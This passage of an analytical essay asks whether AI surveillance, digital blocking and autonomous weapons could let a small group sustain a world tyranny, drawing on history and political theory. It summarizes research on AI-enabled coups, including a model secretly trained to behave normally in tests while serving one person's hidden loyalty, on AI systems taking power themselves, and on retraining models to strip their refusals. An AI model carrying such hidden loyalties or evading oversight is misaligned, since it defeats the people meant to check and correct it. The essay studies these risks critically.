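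All of this assumes an accuracy that nobody has measured. Engineers can test face recognition because they know who is in the photographs. To test a detector of plots, they would need a large number of confirmed plotters and some assurance that future plotters would behave the same way. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would put 82 million innocent people on the list.

### Hiding from the machines

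East Germans who feared the Stasi sealed their letters with layers of glue or called from public telephones. Some sent ironic greetings to whoever was reading or listening. According to the Bundesarchiv, they also took clicks on the line and slow post as signs of surveillance, often wrongly. This benefited the Stasi, because people were careful even when nobody was monitoring them.

Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends ways to limit surveillance, such as posting less online, using a VPN to hide internet traffic and asking data brokers to delete personal records. These measures depend on a government that permits them. A world state could ban VPNs and would have no reason to let people delete their records.

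Avoiding technology altogether is harder to forbid but easier to notice. If nearly everyone carries a phone, the twelve officers who leave theirs at home every Tuesday create a pattern. They could have their wives carry the phones elsewhere, or pass notes by hand and never meet in groups larger than two. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a Pakistani garrison town without a telephone or an internet connection while the United States searched for him. American intelligence eventually found him by following a courier. Someone who can send messages only by courier may stay hidden for years, but will struggle to direct an uprising.

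Surveillance probably keeps groups of careful people small and slow, even if it doesn't find all of them. A small group can still kill a ruler or sabotage a data centre, but recruiting a regiment is much harder because each new member makes the group more likely to be noticed.

Large parts of the world are also still hard to monitor. Roughly two billion people don't use the internet, and several hundred million have no electricity at home. Many of them live in places where there are few cameras and people pay in cash. Language models tend to be worse at languages with little written text. Satellites and drones can photograph a truck on a mountain road, but they can't pick up the passengers' conversation.

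A ruler could watch these places with human staff, as the Stasi did. At the Stasi's ratio, watching two billion people would take about 11 million staff, most of them recruited from the region because they would need to speak its languages. It would be cheaper to leave the villages alone and watch the roads, ports and towns. Isolated farmers are unlikely to overthrow a world government by themselves. But as long as such regions exist, rebels would have somewhere to hide, which Kant thought they would lack under a world tyranny. These regions may not stay unwatched, since a ruler who could afford Bostrom's devices could also afford to put up masts.

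### What frightened people do not show

The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn from what they say. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. People who expect punishment for complaining will praise the government in public, vote for it and clap at its parades whether or not they support it, so the ruler can't tell loyal subjects from frightened ones.

The Stasi was partly a way around this. The uprising of June 1953 had taken it by surprise, and in later years it sent the party leadership secret reports on the public mood, which the recipients had to return after reading. Informants could report what people said in kitchens and bars, where they were less careful than at work. By the autumn of 1989 it was obvious that East Germans were unhappy, but it was much harder to know how many would demonstrate once they saw others doing it. Many of the demonstrators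 could not have predicted a month earlier that they would take part.

Thorough AI surveillance could make this problem worse. If people know that AI also monitors their conversations at home, they will stop complaining there, and the ruler will lose the best remaining source of honest opinion. A model trained on those conversations will be unable to distinguish contented people from frightened people imitating them. Police records have a similar fault. A model trained on past arrests learns whom the police suspected, so if they mostly suspected students and priests, it will keep flagging students and priests and miss a general who is plotting against the ruler.

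Defenders of the technology can reply that AI doesn't need to rely on what people say, because it can infer what they conceal. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the example of the American retailer Target, which can detect some customers' pregnancies from their purchases within weeks of conception. A government has far more data than a shop, and might notice that someone lingers over a banned song or has drifted away from friends who joined the ruling party.

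This works when predictions can be checked, as they can with pregnancy. Within nine months, many of the women a retailer picked out will be buying nappies, so it can see which predictions were right and correct the model. A government can't reliably check predictions of loyalty this way, because a person may resent it for forty years and never act on it. The prediction that he is loyal will look correct the whole time.

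A ruler could try to produce the missing answers by setting traps. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist organization, known as the Trust, to see who would join it. AI could run millions of such traps at once, each with a chatbot posing as a discontented colleague. The results might be quite accurate until people learned that an invitation to complain was probably a trap. Then the loyal and the disloyal would both turn it down, and the test would no longer distinguish them. The ruler would still benefit, because real conspirators would no longer dare to approach anyone.

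Hidden opinion is a smaller problem for a ruler who only wants to prevent organized resistance. Conspirators have to meet, send messages and obtain weapons, and all of that leaves traces whatever they say in public. In a world without world community, the ruler could assume most people were unwilling subjects and watch for coordination among them.

The problem is more serious for a ruler who wants to know how much more people will put up with. Taxes, shortages or a ban on a religion might be tolerated, or might bring out crowds in two hundred cities in the same week, with no prior conspiracy for the machines to detect. A dictator today can get some idea of the danger by studying people who are freer to speak, such as emigrants or the inhabitants of a similar country next door, but a world state would have neither.

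## Can machines replace soldiers and police?

A ruler can use surveillance to detect crowds gathering in two hundred cities, but people or machines still have to disperse them. Morgenthau expected a world state held by force to fail because its soldiers and police would not stay loyal. Software can already do the parts of their work that involve denying people things, such as a payment or a train ticket, and machines can kill with little human help. Machines are much worse at arresting and guarding people, and they need many people to keep them running.

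### When enforcers refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. Some of the militiamen, factory workers with part-time training, had not reported for duty. The acting head of the district's Communist party called Berlin for a decision. When none came, he let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

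Nobody ordered the men in Leipzig to shoot, so it was not quite a mutiny. But the officials had to guess how many would obey such an order, and what would happen if the rest refused in front of 70,000 people. An official with 8,000 armed robots would not have faced that uncertainty, although he might still have been unwilling to order a massacre.

In Egypt, police fought protesters in Cairo and other cities on 28 January 2011 and were overwhelmed, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the people, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned. In *Changing sides doesn’t always make for transformation* (2017), Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, questions the usual account, in which masses of ordinary Egyptians turned one part of the regime against the other. The generals had their own reasons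 to drop Mubarak, who seemed to be preparing to hand power to his son, a banker with no military career. In August 2013, with a general in charge, police and soldiers killed at least 800 people in one day while clearing a protest camp. Whether Egyptian forces would fire on Egyptians evidently depended on who gave the order and who was in the crowd.

A ruler can also overcome an officer's refusal to obey. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators. The government arrested him, gave his command to someone else and brought in more units from outside the city. The army then shot its way to Tiananmen Square.

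Researchers have tried to measure how much refusal by soldiers and police matters. Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared all the major violent and nonviolent campaigns they knew of between 1900 and 2006, and argued that nonviolent ones are more likely to make security forces change sides. Nepstad (2016), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, quotes their later book as finding that civil resistance is 46 times more likely to bring about regime change if the military defects. The 46 must refer to odds, since even a 3 per cent chance of success could not become 46 times larger. In terms of odds, a 9 per cent chance would rise to about 82 per cent.

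Some of that effect probably runs the other way, because soldiers tend to desert governments that are already losing. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera and Gates, 2026) also describes the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause defection as limited and mixed. It attributes this partly to earlier measures that lumped together different kinds of disloyalty, such as staying in barracks and joining the rebels, which do a government very different amounts of harm. After separating these kinds, the paper finds that nonviolent campaigns do set off more large-scale shifts of loyalty, but only of certain types.

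In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth named four things a successful nonviolent campaign needs, among them large, sustained participation and loyalty shifts in the security forces. In an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that numbers matter "because they can provoke these shifts in loyalty". An often-cited example is Serbia in 2000, where police stood aside as crowds forced out Slobodan Milošević. If Chenoweth is right, a crowd facing machines would lose much of the advantage of being large.

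Rulers can also reduce the risk of refusal without AI. According to the Peace Science Digest, which summarizes research on conflict, security forces are less likely to defect when the government has split them into specialized services. For an average country facing an opposition campaign, the likelihood of defection in a given year falls from 76 per cent with minimal splitting to 14 per cent with moderate splitting. This counts against Morgenthau, but he was asking whether a state could last. If the risk stayed at 14 per cent and each year were independent, the chance of at least one defection in ten years of unrest would still be 78 per cent.

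### Blocking instead of arresting

AI-enabled enforcement can be digital or physical. Digital enforcement shuts people out of the systems they need to pay, travel, work or communicate. Physical enforcement means arresting, guarding and fighting.

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used digital Covid-19 health codes against bank customers. Several rural banks had frozen the customers' deposits, and many customers planned to travel to the city to protest. Everyone had to show a health code on their phone to enter a station or a shop. The officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, falsely marking them as an infection risk and barring them from public transport. The authorities later punished five people for changing the codes.

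Digital enforcement can hide its purpose from most of the people who carry it out, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what he is being asked to do. Five officials could not have stopped 1,317 people at railway stations by themselves. They relied on the staff who checked codes at the doors, and those staff had no reason to refuse because they did not know that a red code had anything to do with a protest.

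Cutting people off from services can cover far more people than physical enforcement. By the end of 2018, Chinese authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by people on official blacklists, many of whom were listed for unpaid court debts. The payment company Visa handles more than 200 billion payments a year with about 30,000 employees, a third as many as the Stasi had, though the banks that issue its cards employ many more. A world government that controlled such a network would need technicians and someone to decide whom to cut off, but not a loyal official in every shop.

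A ruler can use the same methods on soldiers. A 2023 Russian law bars men who ignore an electronic call-up notice from leaving the country and, after a few weeks, from driving or taking out a loan. Deserters whose phones, bank cards and identity documents all stopped working would struggle to get home from a posting abroad, let alone organize a mutiny. Digital enforcement therefore weakens Morgenthau's argument even if human soldiers still do all the fighting.

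However, blocking does little against people who have already arrived, so a government then needs physical force. In July 2022 about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away. Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access on the same day that crowds defeated its police. A government also needs force against people who have lost their wages, phones and right to travel, because they have less to fear from further blocking.

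### Drones, ground robots and their crews

Of the work that soldiers and police do, machines have advanced furthest in killing. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the AI model Claude could be deployed so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike. Claude is a general-purpose model that many people use for office work and programming, so targeting no longer necessarily requires software designed for war.

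Drones cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Operators steer most of these drones by video, but some carry software that locks on to a target and flies the last stretch without an operator if jamming cuts the link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. People planned both attacks and controlled the machines remotely, and soldiers still had to take charge of the prisoners.

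The crews behind such machines can be large. In 2011, the US Air Force counted 168 people needed to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who studied its video. At that rate, keeping one Predator in the air for every million people on Earth would take about 1.4 million staff. AI can now do much of the flying and most of the initial video review. Companies that stage light shows fly more than 10,000 small drones from a single computer. But crews still set out, charge and repair those drones, even though no one is attacking them.

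Even a modest cut in staff would help a ruler, because the ruler could be more selective. To put 8,000 men on the streets of Leipzig, the East German government had to use nearly everyone available, including militiamen who did not want to be there. If 200 people with machines could have done the same work, the government could have picked the 200 most devoted.

Arresting people is much harder to automate than shooting at them. In 2023 New York's police tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. It had cameras but no arms, couldn't climb stairs, and was accompanied by human officers. The police retired it within months. Legged robots can now climb stairs, but an arrest can also require getting into a flat, telling the suspect apart from a relative, and handcuffing someone who is struggling without seriously injuring them. No police force appears to have handed arrests over to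 machines.

This gap could lead an automated regime to kill more people. A government with plenty of armed drones and few police would find it easier to kill suspects than to question them. By the earlier arithmetic, nearly all the suspects from a first screening of the whole population would be innocent.

Guarding looks easier to automate, since a fence stays in one place. Israel built a barrier around Gaza with cameras, sensors and machine guns that soldiers could fire from a distant control room, and it kept fewer troops nearby partly because of the barrier. This worked for years against people who approached a few at a time. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used cheap drones to drop explosives on the cameras, communication towers and guns, and then broke through in dozens of places. The defences failed along much of the barrier within an hour or so, and too few soldiers were stationed behind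 it to respond.

### Machines loyal to one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most developed case that machines could free a ruler from dependence on human enforcers. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has protected countries from would-be dictators. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might take power without them. The paper describes three ways this might happen.

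A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey them personally instead of the law. Each new system might seem like ordinary modernization until the leader had enough of them to ignore the courts and the generals. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours similarly warns that autonomous weapons "may put entire armies in the hands of one person".

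The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests when it mattered. If the company then used the model to help build later models, the model could pass its hidden loyalty on to them. An army that bought these models would not know whose orders they would follow in a crisis.

A few people in a company or government could also keep the strongest AI to themselves. They could run very large numbers of copies, each better than human experts at hacking, strategy or weapons design, while their opponents had only weaker models. The AI's superior ability would make this dangerous even if everyone knew whom it was loyal to.

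All three routes assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for a coup. The first two also assume that governments will give AI control over weapons or other vital systems, and that safeguards won't detect or prevent the misplaced loyalty in time. Armies have some reason to hand over this control, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, but generals do not want a president's machines to replace them.

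The argument also assumes that the AI will do what the coup's leader wants. A comment under *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that this assumption would be dangerous for the leader, because someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the leader would have made it very easy for the AI to take power instead.

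Machines would also have to do more to sustain a world state than to carry out a coup. A coup can succeed in days, and its leader takes over a country whose teachers and tax collectors mostly carry on as before. A world ruler would need machines that stayed loyal permanently, through repairs, new models and changes of leadership.

### Is a machine more loyal than a soldier?

Machines are more dependable than soldiers and police in some ways. Homesickness, bribes and fear of a future war-crimes trial can influence people, but they don't affect a drone. Software will also work much the same in Lyon and Lagos, whereas the constables in the earlier example would bring different loyalties to each city.

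But machines that run the same software can fail at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Human soldiers make mistakes too, but millions of them are very unlikely to be incapacitated at once. If a regime depended on machine enforcers, a population that had been waiting for a chance to revolt might take it during such a failure.

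An attacker could try to cause the failure by gaining control of the software updates for a drone fleet. The attacker could then turn the whole fleet against the state at once, with few or no accomplices. The 1857 mutiny in India, by contrast, spread from regiment to regiment over weeks, which gave the British time to find units that would stay loyal. Rebels might find taking over a fleet easier than persuading soldiers, if they had the skill and could hide from surveillance while they worked.

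Cutting the machines off from outside signals would protect them against some attacks, and many armies have moved toward this because of jamming. But it also makes the machines harder to correct, because commanders can't call back a drone that operates without a radio link.

A ruler could borrow the older remedy of splitting the security forces and use several AI systems from separate teams, so that no single fault or traitor could disable them all. But this would give more people the power to alter the machines, and the ruler might struggle to tell which systems were reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

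AI models also refuse orders, sometimes because their developers want them to. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked its model Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. These restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

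Such refusals are easier to remove than a soldier's conscience. A government that has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can usually retrain it until it stops refusing. That would take a few skilled, willing engineers, whereas a ruler with human troops would have to change the minds of thousands. A government without the weights has to negotiate with the developer, as the United States found in 2026.

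### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms prohibited the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of Defense wanted the company to relax these limits. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government rejected any restrictions.

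On 3 March 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Hegseth relied on two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. In August a California judge called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

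The appeals court accepted that the department had a real problem. Claude had already refused some tasks, and there was a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way abroad. This left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended", the same worry commanders have always had about troops.

The judges disagreed over whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. According to the trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's conduct was enough, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA sides with her and objects that the ruling groups openly agreed contract terms with sabotage. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to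 rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written in late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree.

The dispute shows how a developer could obstruct a would-be world ruler, and how the ruler could respond. A developer can refuse on behalf of every copy of a model at once, before any operation starts, which no regiment can do. The department treated this as a serious obstacle, but it responded by excluding the supplier, much as the Chinese government replaced General Xu. A government can then turn to a developer with fewer scruples or build a model itself.

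A state that replaces soldiers with AI may find objectors among the engineers who build the AI, and they may gain some of the power to refuse that soldiers have had until now. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although both companies compete with it. Such engineers would be in a much weaker position under a world state held by force. Anthropic was able to sue the government and win in one of the two courts. A world ruler would not have to allow independent courts, and a developer who opposed the ruler would have no other country to move to.

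### Which jobs still need a willing person

A person can be willing without being devoted. A mechanic who services drones for the wages is willing enough for most purposes. On that understanding, the jobs divide roughly as follows:

| Job | What machines could do by late 2026 | What still needs willing people |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking payments, travel and messages | Nearly all of the routine work | Setting the rules and maintaining the systems |
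| Attacking people or vehicles in the open | Finding the target and striking it | Supply, repair and overall command |
| Guarding a border or a prison | Watching, raising the alarm and shooting | Responding to a break-in, and looking after prisoners |
| Arresting and searching | Locating the suspect | Nearly all of the physical work |
| Building and repairing the machines | Much of the programming and fault-finding | Most of the hands-on work |

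The number of people needed for enforcement depends mostly on how often the ruler has to make arrests. If digital enforcement and fear kept nearly everyone obedient, a world state might manage with far fewer than the eight million police that ordinary police-to-population ratios implied for 1950. If many people resisted, it would need either millions of human police or a willingness to kill people it could not arrest.

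Machines would also change whose loyalty a ruler needs. A ruler could tolerate considerable disloyalty among mechanics and constables, who can each damage a few drones or let a few suspects go, but almost none among the engineers who can change the software on every drone.

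## Whose support would the rulers still need, and could their rule last?

Political philosophers have long argued that every government, however brutal, depends on what people think of it. If they are right, even a world ruler with automated enforcers would need the support of perhaps a few thousand people. Those people would have to agree on a successor when the ruler died.

### Hume's guards and Arendt's robots

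The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how a few people can govern the many, who are always physically stronger. He answered that rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Guards in both places did turn on their rulers. Egypt's mamluks, who were slave soldiers, killed a sultan in 1250 and soon took the throne. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor and auctioned the throne.

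People can hold the opinion Hume had in mind without liking their government. They may support it because they think they benefit from it and couldn't easily get a better one, or because they think it has a right to rule, often just because it has ruled for a long time. So a tyrant can keep a guard's support if the guard likes his pay and sees no better employer.

Hume thought fear alone could not keep a ruler in power, because one man's own strength is limited. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders. Machines would change this, because someone facing an armed drone can fear the ruler without having to guess what anyone else thinks of him.

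Hume's argument doesn't imply that a dictator has to please the public. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that dictators who defied public opinion would be overthrown. Bryan Caplan (2007), also an economist, replies in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline them. Hume's examples fit Caplan's view, since the sultan could ignore his subjects as long as he kept his guards' support.

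In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, which most theorists had treated as the same thing. Power, in her sense, belongs to people who act together, so it always requires many people. Violence requires tools, and someone with good enough tools can manage without many people up to a point. For example, a robber with a gun can make a bank clerk obey instantly without having any supporters.

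Governments use both power and violence, but Arendt thought their violence depended on their power, because somebody has to be willing to fire the weapons. During the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, the weapons changed hands within hours once people stopped obeying orders. She wrote that "No government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed." Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and slave owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on solidarity with one another.

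Arendt made one exception, for future robot soldiers, which would eliminate the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She quoted a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but they still have not done so nearly sixty years later.

Arendt thought that a man commanding robot soldiers could destroy people at the push of a button, but that violence could never create power. Bombing Lagos, for example, would not get its dockers and customs clerks to run the port well. This is why, in her account, a foreign invader immediately looks for local people to govern through. Robot soldiers would therefore not solve Niebuhr's problem of cooperation.

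In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), Roger Berkowitz saw drones as early versions of Arendt's robots. He conceded that people must still build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant is fully independent. But he thought programmers and electricians would find their jobs much easier to justify to themselves than soldiers and secret agents would. That is probably true of most of them, but in 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against helping the Pentagon analyse drone video, and the company then let the contract lapse. Those employees risked much less than a world ruler's engineers would.

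### Who could still refuse

A world state with automated enforcers would still depend on its ruling group, its technicians, its workers and taxpayers, and the public of whichever nation dominated it.

Members of the ruling group already command the ministries, the regions and the AI systems, so they can remove a ruler and leave the rest of the state running. Colleagues of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did this in October 1964, when they called him back from his holiday to a meeting and voted him out.

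Many of the technicians never touch a weapon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Together the two firms employ well over 100,000 people. If they all stopped working, the drones would keep flying because existing chips last for years, so a ruler would have some time to force or bribe them back.

A strike by ordinary workers can take effect much faster. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The troops obeyed him, but a general strike cut off transport, electricity and water, many officials ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days. AI could now do much of what those officials refused to do, such as drafting decrees and releasing payments, but it would be less help with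 physical work such as repairing a power station.

Kapp had little time to use force against the strikers. A ruler with more time can get a great deal out of unwilling people. During the Second World War, Germany took more than a third of France's output in some years. But it relied on the French government at Vichy and on French officials to keep the trains and tax offices working, much as Arendt would have expected.

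The dominant nation's public matters because a world state would probably draw its most trusted staff from that nation. That public might decide the state was not worth the trouble. The Soviet Union ended partly because Russia, its largest republic, no longer wanted it. In December 1991 Russia's elected president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed with the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus to dissolve the union.

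People in the dominant nation might also fear for themselves. Arendt recalled a worry from the days of the British Empire, that a government used to ruling distant peoples by violence would end up treating the English the same way. A fleet of police drones makes that worry more reasonable, since the drones would work just as well at home.

### How few supporters could a ruler manage with?

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain how rulers keep office. The selectorate is everyone whose support could in principle help make someone ruler. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office, and the ruler must satisfy this group before anyone else.

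A democratic government needs the support of millions of voters, too many to bribe one by one, so it has to offer roads and schools that benefit everybody. A dictator who depends on a few hundred generals and officials can reward them personally. Automation makes loyalty cheaper to buy if it reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs. If a world ruler has $1 trillion a year for supporters and needs a million of them, each can have $1 million. If machines reduce that number to a thousand, the ruler can give each of them $1 billion, or pay them $1 million each and keep the other $999 billion.

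The theory also explains that a well-paid supporter seldom joins a coup because the next ruler may not need him. In the simplest version of the theory, if a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from 100,000 suitable people, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the next coalition. A conspirator would have to promise an enormous reward to make joining worth the risk.

Automation might make the ruler's supporters less loyal, because it could shrink the selectorate (the pool of people from which a ruler can draw supporters) even faster than the coalition (the supporters the ruler needs). If the state depended on 50 engineers and only 100 people in the world understood its AI well enough to do the job, each engineer would have an even chance of a place under the next ruler. Paying so few engineers would cost little, but they would be much readier to change sides. The ruler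 could train thousands more so that no engineer was indispensable, but each new engineer would also learn how to take over the machines.

A ruler might escape this problem by having AI maintain the AI. But to shrink the coalition to one person, the ruler would need machines that could also mine ore, make chips, repair power lines and produce food, or a stock of equipment large enough to last the rest of the ruler's life. As of late 2026, nobody has such machines or such a stock.

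Even with such machines, a lone ruler would be easy to impersonate. Human guards recognize their ruler and might notice if someone forged his orders or if he had lost his mind. Machines that obey whoever holds a secret key would obey a thief or a ruler with dementia. The ruler could have the AI judge whether an order was genuine and sane, but the AI could then refuse his orders, as the guards of Hume's sultan could.

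A coalition of a few hundred or a few thousand people therefore seems much more plausible than one person ruling alone, at least for any period longer than a crisis.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments could stop needing their populations without anybody planning it. Citizens influence a state most visibly by voting, but the paper puts more weight on the influence they have because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Rulers who needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats needed the population to go along with them, and people to staff the security forces.

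AI could weaken this influence if companies and governments replace people with cheaper or faster machines. If AI produced most of the wealth, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and lose little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil. These governments can tax lightly, buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else.

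Iran was one of these states in 1978, when its oil workers went on strike against the Shah. Output fell from nearly six million barrels a day to well under two million, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. His government could do without most taxpayers, but it had become more dependent on the tens of thousands of people who produced the oil. A state that lived on AI profits might be similarly vulnerable to strikes by the staff of its data centres and power stations.

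Partial automation could even strengthen the remaining workers for a time, because if machines do nine-tenths of the work, production still stops when nobody does the last tenth. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Workers lose their bargaining power only when machines can do nearly everything.

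The economy of late 2026 is a long way from that point. AI writes a great deal of software and does a growing share of office work, but people still do most of the world's work. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, according to the paper. Worldwide, pay is roughly $60 trillion a year, about half of all output, while companies that sell AI and AI chips take in hundreds of billions. Those sales understate what AI contributes, because a cheap subscription can replace much more expensive labour, but even several times that amount would be far less than total pay.

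Government income also seems to depend mostly on workers. The United States federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, and about a tenth from taxes on companies. A world ruler who took over today's economy would need a working population almost as much as any earlier government did.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, however, is a forecast of what would happen if AI became a better substitute for people in almost every job. Its argument also depends partly on competition between countries, which would hand more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind their rivals. A world state would have no rivals, so it could keep people in more jobs. It might still automate those jobs to save money, or because it trusted machines more.

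A ruler who no longer needed anyone's labour might not benefit in the end, because the state might also be able to run without a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians would rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and eventually for knowing what the law was. Politicians, as well as citizens, could then lose control over decisions.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, while the Soviet Communist Party governed for 74 but greatly reduced its killing after Stalin's death. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan thinks regimes like these were mostly unlucky rather than bound to be short-lived. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao held power until they died.

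In Caplan's account, succession was the weak point of these regimes. Khrushchev kept Stalin's system but released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping, who won the struggle that followed Mao's death in 1976, in practice gave farming back to families and let people lead fairly normal lives. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control, and within seven years the Soviet Union had dissolved.

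Caplan argues that these systems changed when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. These leaders had lost their belief in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. High officials saw this most clearly because they travelled. Poverty did not end these systems, he argues, since they were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

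A regime could close its borders to protect its future leaders from such comparisons. But it would then miss out on foreign ideas, and its neighbours would eventually grow strong enough to overthrow it. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma" in his blog summary of the chapter (Econlib, 2005).

A world state would escape the dilemma. There would be no freer country to envy and no neighbour to keep up with, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan adds that stagnation would even help, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only the changes that endanger the regime.

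He may be too confident that comparison with freer countries did the damage. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, the government released more than a million prisoners on the initiative of Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police and was unlikely to have been moved by liberal ideas. All of Stalin's heirs had lived in fear of arrest. Beria's colleagues had him shot that December, but afterwards they mostly stopped killing one another. Leaders of a world state would have the same reason to want less terror, even without a freer country for comparison.

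Arendt explained the change differently. She thought terror eventually destroys a society's ability to act together, and that Stalin's officials realized they were heading for "a paralysis of the whole country". Caplan points out that the Soviet economy under Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast, which counts against her view. But if she was even partly right, terror would weaken a world state from within, unless machines did the work that frightened people do badly.

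North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, next door to a far richer South Korea. Kim Jong Un had seen a freer country when he went to school in Switzerland, but he still kept his father's system. So either comparison with freer countries doesn't always destroy a ruler's belief in his own system, or rulers can keep a system they don't believe in when the alternative is losing power.

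People in a world state could still compare its rule with something else. Its first subjects would remember life before it, and some provinces would be richer or more gently governed than others. The state would also lose the benefit of having foreign enemies. Caplan cites George Orwell's argument in *1984* that hostile totalitarian states prop one another up, because war keeps their people fervent. Without foreign enemies, a world ruler could blame shortages only on traitors.

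What happens after the terror ends matters more for a world state. Khrushchev and Deng made their countries less totalitarian, and the Communist Party still governs China. A world state could also become less totalitarian and remain both a world state and a tyranny. But when Gorbachev loosened control, the Soviet Union broke into fifteen countries along national lines. A world state without a world community would have many more national divisions along which it could break up.

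### Making a regime permanent

AI might help rulers with the problem of succession in two ways. It could speed up medical research so much that they lived far longer. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition. Rulers could also leave the state to an AI. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the army and the surveillance system and instructs it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator dies.

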